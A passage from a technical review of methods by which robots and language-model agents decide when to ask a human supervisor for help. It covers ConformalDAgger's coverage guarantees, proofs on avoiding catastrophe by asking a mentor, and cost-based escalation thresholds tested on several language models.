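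Zhao and colleagues state this limit for the actual share of uncovered actions, but their proof averages over the random arrival of labels. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) and *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describe the limit as a guarantee about expected coverage. In a single run of 1,000 steps with p = 0.2 and α = 0.1, randomness in which steps receive labels typically shifts the actual share by about two percentage points.

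The guarantee is about coverage, not directly about whether the robot succeeds. If a robot wipes in a straight line when the supervisor would zigzag, the supervisor's actions can fall outside the interval even if the robot erases the mark. Another robot might close its gripper slightly too early and drop a cup, even though the supervisor's action was inside the interval. An interval wide enough to include every possible action would always cover the supervisor's action but would not make the robot safer.

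The value of α also does not determine how often the robot asks for help. Two robots could each leave 10% of the supervisor's actions uncovered, one with intervals 0.02 wide and the other with intervals 0.10 wide. With the simulated robot's settings, the first would ask for help at about 2% of steps and the second at about 98%.

### Short episodes and resets

With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the limit is 25/T, which is 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 25 points after 100. With α = 0.1, up to 35% of actions could be uncovered after 100 steps without violating the guarantee.

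Resetting q after each episode prevents the limit from tightening over time. Fifteen episodes of 100 steps have the same 25-point limit as one, while a continuous run of 1,500 steps would have a limit of 1.7 points. One reason to reset is that a retrained policy makes different errors, so the old estimate may no longer fit. But if the policy has not yet learned the supervisor's new method, every episode starts with intervals that are too narrow, and the algorithm has to widen them again. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually run for limited periods, and they rely on experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

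They also used large steps, which help q adapt quickly. In the simulated robot tests, γ was 0.6 times the largest recent score, so if p is 0.2, one uncovered action raises q by 2.7 times that score. Steps this large can also make the intervals much wider. In the share-price tests, raising the step setting from 0.1 to 1.0, with the division by p, increased coverage from 90.3% to 93.7% but made the intervals nine times as wide on average.

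### When the chance of a label is wrong

Some mistakes about p do little harm. If the algorithm assumes p is 20% when it is always 10%, q moves half as fast but settles at the same value.

The problem is more serious if the chance of a step being labelled depends on whether the robot is right. Suppose the supervisor steps in at 60% of the steps where their action would be uncovered and 10% of the steps where it would be covered, while the algorithm assumes 20% throughout. The algorithm adjusts q until 10% of the labelled actions are uncovered, but at that point only 1.8% of all actions are uncovered. The intervals are too wide, and the robot asks for help too often. If the two rates were reversed, perhaps because the camera view tends to fail in awkward corners where the robot also makes mistakes, the algorithm would settle with 40% of all actions uncovered.

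Supervisors in human-gated control tend to step in because something looks wrong, so whether they provide a label probably depends on the robot's errors. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their robot test by having the interface prompt the operator at random, with a 20% chance at any point. These prompts serve much the same purpose as ASkDAgger's random requests.

The recorded labels can't reveal this kind of bias. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) shows how little we can infer from labelled steps about unlabelled ones. If 20% of steps have labels and 10% of the labelled actions are uncovered, the overall uncovered share could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. Tu and Giesecke's forecasting method held up in tests where labelling depended on the outcome, but it also uses related data series whose outcomes are always visible, which a single robot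 doesn't have.

If the chance of a label is close to zero, each label changes q by a large amount. At p = 0.01, with γ still 0.05, one uncovered action adds 4.5 to q, even though the scores never exceed 1. The robot might then ask for help for the rest of the episode. Over 100 steps, the uncovered share would be guaranteed only to stay within 120 percentage points of α, which rules out nothing. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) reports a related problem with upper limits predicted for agents when some outcomes are hidden. Weighting by the inverse of the chance of observing an outcome keeps coverage valid but can make the limits far too cautious.

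At p = 0, the algorithm stops learning. This could happen to the physical robot if nobody prompted the operator at random. Once the interval was narrower than τ, the robot would not request help, so it would receive no labels and the interval would stay narrow for the rest of the episode, however much the supervisor's wishes had changed.

Hou and colleagues' system for checking numerical solutions does not have to guess p, because the program sets it. The program decides at random whether to request each check, with a higher probability for more uncertain answers. A robot can do the same for its own requests, but it still has to estimate how often the supervisor will step in without being asked.

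### Simulated tests with a changing supervisor

Zhao and colleagues first tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated robot moving a cup to a goal, with a program in place of the human supervisor. They trained the initial policy on 10 demonstrations, then ran 15 episodes, each with two attempts of up to 100 steps. The program stepped in without being asked at 20% of steps. The training data held only the latest 300 examples, so old demonstrations gradually dropped out.

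In one test, the program switched to a new goal in the fifth episode. Interventions in that episode rose from about 20% of steps to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies partly on disagreement between policies. The program stepped in at 20% of steps anyway, which implies that the robot asked for help at about half of the steps with ConformalDAgger and about an eighth with EnsembleDAgger. All of EnsembleDAgger's networks had learned to go to the old goal, so the switch was unlikely to make them disagree.

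The share of uncovered actions peaked at 40% for ConformalDAgger and later settled near 20%. For EnsembleDAgger it reached 100% and settled near 40%. However, Zhao and colleagues had to construct EnsembleDAgger's intervals, using three standard deviations of the networks' actions, and these intervals are not calibrated to cover the supervisor's actions. ConformalDAgger's retrained policy also matched the new behaviour sooner, which is more relevant to the task. LazyDAgger used more interventions than ConformalDAgger after the change.

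The advantage was less consistent when the goal moved in three smaller stages. ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger had similar intervention rates after the first and last moves, and ConformalDAgger's was higher only after the middle one. When the goal stayed the same, all methods stayed near the 20% level and learned about equally well, although LazyDAgger requested help slightly more often. Results were also similar when the robot started from a new position with the same goal.

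Zhao and colleagues also varied how often the program stepped in without a request. When it stepped in at 90% of steps, every method learned the new goal quickly, since the labels arrived whether or not the robot asked. But when the goal didn't change, more frequent labels made ConformalDAgger's intervals miss more actions than intended. A series of covered actions narrowed the intervals too far, and the episodes were too short for average coverage to recover.

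Zhao and colleagues also compared ConformalDAgger with EnsembleDAgger, LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger on a version of the simulated ring task that Hoque and colleagues had used for ThriftyDAgger, again with a program as supervisor. In one condition the peg stayed in place, and in the other it moved after the initial training. ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than the other three methods, and its policy then succeeded more often in 50 attempts without help. Because its policy had received more help, the result doesn't show that its requests were better chosen. The comparison did not include ThriftyDAgger.

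### Wiping a whiteboard

In the physical test, a robot arm used a sponge to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. An operator used a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate a straight wipe 50 times. The policy predicted the next 16 movements from two camera views. Zhao and colleagues then ran 25 attempts in which the robot could get help from the operator, who either kept wiping straight or switched to a zigzag. Each intervention lasted 16 timesteps unless the robot requested more help.

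The robot experiment used an α of 0.1, a step size of 0.15 times the largest recent score, and a τ of 0.07. It tracked only the position of the robot's hand, so a change in how the operator angled the sponge would not have widened the interval by itself.

In one example attempt with straight wipes, the operator's natural variation widened the interval somewhat, but never enough to trigger a request. In an example with zigzags, the interval's width crossed the cutoff about halfway through. Across attempts, ConformalDAgger's requests increased markedly when the operator switched to zigzags, while EnsembleDAgger's and SafeDAgger's rose only slightly. LazyDAgger triggered requests at similar points within an attempt, but not reliably in every attempt, so it collected less data on zigzag wiping.

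After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy made clearer zigzags than policies trained with the other methods. Zhao and colleagues judged this from the shapes of the paths and did not report how often each policy erased the line. The test therefore shows that the robot detected and learned a new preference, but not that it failed less often.

A wide interval also doesn't show what kind of help the robot needs. The supervisor may want something different, or the robot may be unable to do what they want. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, separates these cases. The robot predicts the outcomes of several action sequences, and a vision-language model compares them with the instruction. The robot asks a question in words if several outcomes seem acceptable, and requests a physical intervention if only "none of the above" remains. Yuan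 and colleagues set the threshold from a separate calibration set of whole task sequences, so unlike ConformalDAgger's estimate, it does not adjust during use.

### A cutoff still set by hand

ConformalDAgger updates the interval automatically, but an engineer has to choose the width, τ, at which the robot asks for help. Zhao and colleagues picked τ by trial and error so that the robot asked for some help, but not too much, in the first episodes. They settled on 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the physical robot.

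An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper, by Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, tests how much the choice of cutoff matters. With a cutoff of 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger detected the change of goal, but they requested help 70% to 80% of the time even in the first episode, long before the change. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger no longer detected the change. ConformalDAgger left a fairly steady share of actions uncovered for cutoffs between 0.03 and 0.15, but at 0.18 or 0.21 it could stop flagging high uncertainty and rely on the labels that arrived without a request.

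The starting values help explain the high request rate at 0.03. The reset starts every episode with intervals that extend 0.01 to either side of the robot's action in all four components, even if the policy has become more accurate. Each interval is therefore 0.02 wide, and the overall width, which is the length of the vector of the four widths, is 0.04, already above the cutoff. By the formula for r, the robot has a 73% chance of asking for help at the first step, and the program's own 20% chance of stepping in brings the chance of either to 78%.

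An engineer could instead set τ at a quantile of the interval widths recorded while the supervisor's method stayed the same, and then keep it fixed. If the system kept recomputing τ, the threshold would rise as the intervals widened after a change in method, and the robot would request help less often while it still needed it.

Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, also kept a quantile threshold fixed, but they did so to let requests decline as the expert's data grew. Their novelty score is the distance from a state to the Kth nearest state in that data, and they set the threshold from runs of the initial policy. As the data grew, fewer states exceeded the threshold. Recomputing the threshold removed most of the decline in requests. On simulated robot tasks, their method matched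 or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer labels than DAgger. This approach would be less useful for the whiteboard task, where the supervisor's method changed but much of what the robot saw was already familiar.

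## Proofs about agents that ask for help

ConformalDAgger's guarantee limits the average share of the supervisor's actions that fall outside the intervals. If nobody can undo a mistake, a low average isn't enough. An agent that adds a 1% chance of disaster at each of 10,000 steps will almost certainly cause one. The total risk over the run has to be small, and if the agent is to work alone eventually, its requests for help have to become rare too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when both are possible.

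### The total chance of catastrophe

At each step t, the agent observes a state x_t and either chooses an action y_t or asks the supervisor, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor. The supervisor always answers, and the answer takes effect at once. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action y in state x, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe means any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. Multiplying these chances over all T steps gives the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret is

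R = log ∏ μ_t(x_t, π*(x_t)) − log ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

where π* is the supervisor's policy. If the supervisor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 90% chance, R is about 0.095. The supervisor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent inherits whatever risk the supervisor's own policy carries.

The agent never observes μ, because people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the supervisor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to other states. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

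|μ_t(x, π*(x)) − μ_t(x, π*(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the agent copies what the supervisor did in a similar state x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two states.

### Why rare requests can be fatal

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even under this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret grows without limit if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. In the worst case, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe also falls to zero, even if the supervisor never causes one.

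The proof uses states spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with two actions, and a range divided into equal sections. In each section, an independent coin flip decides which action is safe. The other action adds a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle, as steeply as L allows. Because the coin flips are independent, the agent can't learn from an answer in one section which action is safe in another.

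Suppose L = 1, there are 20,000 sections, and the agent makes 10,000 requests in a million steps. At least half of the sections never receive a request. In those sections the agent guesses wrong about half the time, or on 250,000 steps, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 80,000. Its regret is about 3.1, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 4%.

If there are twice as many sections as requests, an agent that asks for help on a share α of its steps has a regret of about L/(32α), regardless of how long it runs. With L = 1 and α = 0.05, the regret is about 0.6, which corresponds to a 54% chance of avoiding catastrophe. At α = 0.001, the regret is about 31, and the agent has practically no chance of avoiding it. Plaut and colleagues' proof uses the same idea with a different number of sections.

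In the worst case, the supervisor's policy follows no pattern and becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. The positive theorem excludes such policies.

### Policies simple enough to learn

For the positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the supervisor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that would be simple enough to learn if there were no catastrophes. With two actions, either of two conditions is enough.

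The first is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the states are fairly spread out. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which policies in the class can assign actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than some distance". These rules can assign either action to a single state, but none of them brakes for the farther of two cars and not for the nearer one. "Fairly spread out" means that no region of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

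The second, stricter condition is that the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. Under this condition, an opponent may choose the states. The braking rules fail it because an opponent can keep presenting distances between those where the agent knows to brake and those where it knows not to.

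Under either condition, both the regret of Plaut and colleagues' algorithm and the share of steps on which it asks for help approach zero as T grows. They extend the result to more than two actions by learning a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

### The distance cutoff

The algorithm has two parts. The first, a version of the standard method Hedge, assigns a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class. At each step it usually picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and that policy proposes an action. It also asks the supervisor with a fixed probability p, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.

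The second part is a novelty threshold. The algorithm keeps a list of states in which the supervisor has acted and finds the nearest one in which the supervisor chose the proposed action. If that state is farther than a cutoff r from the current state, the algorithm asks for help and adds the supervisor's answer to the list. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent compares its current state only with recorded states that have the same action, so a familiar state can also trigger a request. Suppose the agent proposes not to brake at 20 metres. If the supervisor braked at 19.9 metres and the nearest recorded case of not braking is at 35 metres, the agent compares 20 with 35 rather than 19.9. The score therefore depends on both how new the state is and whether the proposed action was taken in similar states.

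If the agent acts alone and chooses wrongly, the supervisor must have taken the same action in some state within distance r of the current one, so the mistake adds a risk of at most Lr. The Hedge algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and multiplying the two limits bounds the total added risk.

### A longer run needs a stricter cutoff

A mistake has to become less dangerous as the run gets longer, because there is time for more of them. For states with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set

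r = T^(−2/(2n+1)) and p = 1/√(rⁿT)

The cutoff stays fixed during the run, so requests become rarer as labelled states fill the space, as they did with Firouzkouhi and colleagues' frozen threshold. If T is unknown in advance, the algorithm can start with a short horizon and, each time that horizon ends, restart with one twice as long.

Take the braking rule with n = 1, distances rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, and L = 1. The cutoff is T^(−2/3), and the proof limits the expected number of mistakes to Tr(ln(41/r) + 1). Distance requests number at most about 2/r plus the number of mistakes, because the other labelled states with the same action must all be more than r apart. This gives:

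| Steps | Cutoff | Random requests | Distance requests, at most | Share of steps with a request, at most | Added risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 316 | 295 | 61% | 93% |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 21,400 | 12% | 14% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 31.6 million | 2.0 million | 3.4% | 1.9% |

Both the share of requests and the total risk fall as the horizon grows, which no agent could achieve in the coin-flip example. The guarantee is of little use for a run of 1,000 steps. Most requests are random, and the agent needs these in order to learn the supervisor's rule. The novelty threshold accounts for a small share of requests in the longer runs.

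At a fixed horizon, a stricter cutoff reduces risk but leads to more requests. If an engineer halves the cutoff for the million-step run to 0.00005 and adjusts p to match, the limit on added risk falls from 14% to about 4%, while the limit on requests rises from 12% to 18% of steps. Risk falls almost fourfold because the agent makes about half as many mistakes and each is at most half as dangerous.

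These figures get much worse with more dimensions. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the share of requests shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions, which is modest for a robot, this factor is still 0.61 after a billion steps, and reaching 0.1 would take 10⁴² steps.

### Actions that change what comes next

This theorem compares the agent and the supervisor on the same sequence of states, so an agent that drives into a ditch still scores well from then on if it acts as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could earn nearly as much reward as the supervisor, with rare requests for help, when its actions can have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt.

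Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can learn safely by asking for help, even when some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent stuck in a ditch loses reward at every later step. The agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge in this setting, because if one of two untried actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, an agent working alone can only guess.

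Their agent uses the same kind of distance rule. They assume that local generalization also applies to what happens next, so copying the supervisor's action from a nearby state can change the probabilities of the next states only slightly. A wrong turn can lose at most the remaining reward, which is no more than T if each step is worth at most 1. If the total chance of a wrong turn is 1%, the expected loss is at most about 1% of T. So when the total risk falls to zero, the average loss per step does too.

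The new cutoff is T^(−1/(n+1)). For n = 1 and a million steps, it is 0.001, ten times looser than before, and the agent makes about 32,000 random requests instead of 100,000. But the bound on risk falls more slowly with T. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because the bounds are barely useful in high dimensions. They suggest starting from a set of recorded demonstrations so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with requests.

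A supervisor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the request for help with an option to do nothing, which earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of familiar inputs, and only where past results don't show that acting is harmful. The trusted distance grows with the horizon, while the cutoff for requests shrinks. With no one to ask, the agent has to try some unfamiliar cases to find out where acting is worthwhile, and a longer run can absorb larger losses. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find this out.

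### Deferring when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, needed no measure of distance. Their agent starts with a list of possible models of the supervisor, which can be infinite, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the supervisor acts, the agent raises the weights of models that predicted the action well and lowers the others. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps the nth model if

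w_n ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

Here α is a cutoff for plausibility, not a request budget. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the agent asks for help.

Suppose there are three models and two actions:

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of the running total | Probability of left | Probability of right |
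|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, the agent keeps A and B. It goes left with probability 0.7, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, and the probability that it asks rises to 0.7. A lower α makes the agent more cautious because the agent then also considers less likely models.

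This rule can handle a supervisor whose choices vary. If every kept model gives left and right equal probability, the agent picks between them at random and never asks for help. ThriftyDAgger's novelty score can be high when the supervisor's choices vary, even if the situation is familiar.

Let w be the prior weight of the correct model and θ_t the chance of a request at step t. Cohen and colleagues proved that the correct model stays among the kept ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

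E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. Because the sum is finite, requests must become rare, though they may never stop. They also proved that, as long as the agent keeps the correct model, events that would be extremely unlikely under the supervisor stay unlikely under the agent. This covers disasters that nobody has defined in advance, in an environment that never resets. It does require the environment to respond in the same way whether the agent or the supervisor chose the action.

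The bounds are extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the agent keeps the correct model with probability at least 99%, but the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the agent could ask for help at every one of that many steps without exceeding it. Raising α would tighten this limit but increase the chance of discarding the correct model, after which the safety results no longer apply.

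In a simulation, the agent asked for help much less often. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, choosing among about half a million models of the usual adviser. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, roughly 4% of the steps on which a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. But the adviser exactly matched one of the models, as the proofs require. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real person.

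Plaut and colleagues avoided this Bayesian approach because updating the weights is often impractical in complex environments, but work on it continues. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a new proposal by Ebtekar and Cohen for preventing dangerous, novel actions, based on uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have.

### A quantile does not limit distance

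These proofs don't cover a threshold that the system keeps resetting to a quantile of recent scores. Such an agent asks for help at a constant rate, so it never becomes self-sufficient in Plaut and colleagues' sense. A constant rate doesn't remove the risk either. In the coin-flip example, a permanent 5% budget still left a 46% chance of catastrophe.

A quantile threshold does not limit how far an agent can be from a labelled state when it acts alone. Suppose a robot that may ask for help in 1% of states moves to a building where 30% of states are farther than r from any labelled state. The distance rule would make it ask for help in all of those states. A quantile threshold recomputed for the building would rise until only 1% of states triggered a request. The robot would then act alone in the distant states that remain, 29% of the total, where a mistake could add a risk of more than Lr.

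Lowering the budget over time would make requests rare but not solve this problem. Adding a distance cutoff would solve it, but the robot could then exceed its budget, especially at the start. In the million-step braking example, 1,000 labelled states cover at most 20% of the range, so at least 80% of new states would still trigger a request.

### Network scores are not distances

A novelty score from neural networks can fail even with a fixed threshold. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues need a distance that limits the added risk of treating one state like another. The agent doesn't have to know L, the constant in that limit, or how the distance represents each state, but it must find the nearest labelled state exactly. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a suitable distance has to place the two far apart.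 It is an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure such a distance. Without this limit on risk, called local generalization, catastrophe can be unavoidable even if the supervisor's policy is easy to learn.

Disagreement between networks gives no such limit, because the networks can make the same mistake on an input no matter how far it is from the training examples. Cohen and colleagues' proofs don't help here either, since they require at least one of the models the agent compares to be correct.

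Even a few undetected unfamiliar states can account for most of the total risk. If a novelty detector misses 20 of them in a million steps, and acting alone in each carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%.

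## Language-model agents: thresholds based on costs and on what intervention gains

The proofs in the previous section deal with irreversible mistakes. Language-model agents assess loan applications, moderate comments, or write and run code, and most of their mistakes are easier to reverse and have costs that can be estimated. If the supervisor can also estimate the cost of an interruption, these two costs determine a threshold, and nobody has to choose a request budget.

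### A threshold from two costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, considered an agent that makes a prediction and then either acts on it or passes the decision to a person. Asking costs c_a, the value of the person's time. A wrong action costs c_e, and a right one costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_e. Asking is cheaper when c_a is less than this, which means when

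p < 1 − c_a / c_e

Suppose a request for help carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 20. The threshold is then 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the agent asks whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. If it is 90% likely to be right, acting has an expected loss of 2, so it should ask. At 97%, the expected loss from acting is 0.6, so it should act. KnowNo also uses a language model's confidence, but its threshold limits how often the robot errs, regardless of the loss from each error.

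The rule assumes that the person is always right. This is true by definition in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, where the correct answer is whatever people decided. If the person errs with probability e, asking has an expected cost of c_a + e × c_e, and the threshold falls to 1 − e − c_a / c_e. With e = 0.03, the threshold would be 0.92.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by four percentage points, it will act alone when its true chance is only 91%, at an expected cost of 1.8 when asking would cost 1. The same bias would not affect a quantile threshold, which depends only on the order of the scores.

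### The cost ratio behind a quantile

A quantile threshold keeps the supervisor's workload fixed but lets the implied ratio of error cost to request cost vary. An agent that asks whenever its risk exceeds t behaves as if an error cost 1/t times as much as a request, so the ratio changes whenever the quantile's value, t, changes.

As an example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, with risks spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The table compares a request budget of 10% with the cost-based rule, again with costs of 1 and 20:

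| Highest risk | Quantile threshold | Implied cost ratio | Quantile: requests | Quantile: errors | Quantile: total cost | Cost rule: requests | Cost rule: errors | Cost rule: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.6% | 28 | 100 | 16.2 | 424 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 10% | 9% | 11 | 100 | 40.5 | 910 | 500 | 12.5 | 750 |
| 50% | 45% | 2.2 | 100 | 202.5 | 4,150 | 900 | 2.5 | 950 |

The quantile threshold produces 100 requests that are not worth their cost when the work is easy. On hard work, the cost-based rule incurs less than a quarter of the quantile threshold's cost, but only if someone can answer 900 requests.

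A supervisor with time for only 100 requests has to turn down others that would be worth making, so the cost of answering one includes the benefit lost by turning down another. The 45% threshold in the last row would be right if a request cost 9 instead of 1. A quantile threshold therefore acts like a cost-based rule that raises the cost assigned to each request until the number of requests matches the budget. This makes sense if the supervisor's time is fixed, but not if someone picked the budget out of habit.

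### How language models chose between acting and asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. Each prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person.

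All the models asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed widely in how often they asked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices and took the accuracy at which it would ask half the time as its implicit threshold. The formula above converts each threshold into a cost ratio:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in requests |
|---|---|---|
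| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that treats errors as about a fifth as costly, even though no one chose that change. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

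The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, their choices implied overconfidence in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loans and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of comments.

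DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking, which makes 75% the correct threshold. This statement alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices between acting and asking only from 62% to 64%, but the share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76% with the statement alone, and to 87% with more reasoning.

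Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on film ratings, which were not in the training data. However, these prompts included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model generated an unfounded one, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right. All eight models are older than those that now run coding agents, so the particular thresholds are probably out of date.

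### Equal risk, different value of help

Even an accurate estimate of risk can lead to the wrong decision if help does not always work. Let f be the chance of failure if the agent continues and h the chance of failure if someone helps. Asking is worth its cost when

(f − h) × c_e > c_a

If intervening costs 1 and a failure costs 20, help has to lower the chance of failure by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. A risk score estimates f but contains no information about h.

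Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied what happens when a system ignores this difference. Suppose an agent is looking for a mug in a simulated house and has an 80% chance of failing in each of two states. In one, it is searching the wrong room but has plenty of steps left, so a helper would succeed 90% of the time. In the other, it has almost run out of steps, and a helper would succeed only 10% of the time. If success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and a handover costs 0.05, the expected payoffs are:

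| State | Continue | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of steps left | −0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Almost out of steps | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |

With the same risk score, the agent should hand over control if it has many steps left and stop if it has almost none. A rule that uses only the risk score can't distinguish these two cases.

Recalibration cannot fix this. It adjusts scores so that, for example, states with a score of 0.8 fail 80% of the time, but two states that had the same score before the adjustment still have the same score after it. If the adjustment also preserves the order of the scores, the same states lie above the threshold once the threshold is adjusted to match, as with the change of units described earlier.

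Small differences between scores don't help either. If states at 0.78 and 0.82 can be saved but one at 0.80 cannot, no threshold, including a quantile threshold, selects both savable states without the other one. Recalibration can still improve a rule with a fixed numerical threshold, such as 0.95 in the earlier example.

Zhang and colleagues found this mixture of states in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. Where the predicted risk of failure exceeded 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of states and stopping in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed along the risk scale. They measured each rule's regret, or how far its average payoff fell short of the average from choosing the best option in every state. Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret of the rule that used the score stayed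 at 0.318.

### Training the score on what help achieves

An ordinary record shows only the result of what the agent actually did. To find out what would have happened otherwise, Zhang and colleagues replayed the agent to the same point several times and tried each option: continuing, handing over to an expert and stopping. They then trained a predictor to choose among the options. The input features, the type of predictor and the method of setting thresholds stayed the same, and only the quantity it learned to predict changed:

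| Quantity predicted | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Payoff from continuing | 0.451 |
| Gain from handing over instead of continuing | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| Payoff from handing over | 0.094 |

Changing the target from failure to the payoff from handing over removed about four-fifths of the regret. Targeting the gain over continuing did less well, probably because that gain can't show when stopping is best. A large gain might mean that help would succeed, or only that it would fail less badly than continuing.

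The helper in this comparison was an oracle, a program that knew how to complete the task. When Zhang and colleagues limited it to two or three steps, these single targets no longer beat the failure target, and only a version that predicted the payoffs from both continuing and handing over did. A system trained with an excellent helper may therefore need retraining if it has to hand over to a weaker one.

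They also ran a test on 300 new tasks in which a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, finished any task that the agent handed over:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when predicted risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The trained controller completed more tasks with fewer handovers. Some of its advantage may come from better decisions about when to stop, since the test did not separate these from decisions about when to hand over. Its average payoff was only 0.03 higher than if it had stopped every task immediately, partly because a failure lowered the payoff as much as a success raised it. The method made little difference on two sets of reasoning questions, where "help" meant that the same model checked its own answer.

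Neither test involved people. Collecting this kind of data from a human supervisor would take a lot of work, because the supervisor would have to finish tasks from many states in which the agent might have succeeded alone. In another test, however, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the improvement with a quarter of the extra trials, chosen where the predictions were least certain.

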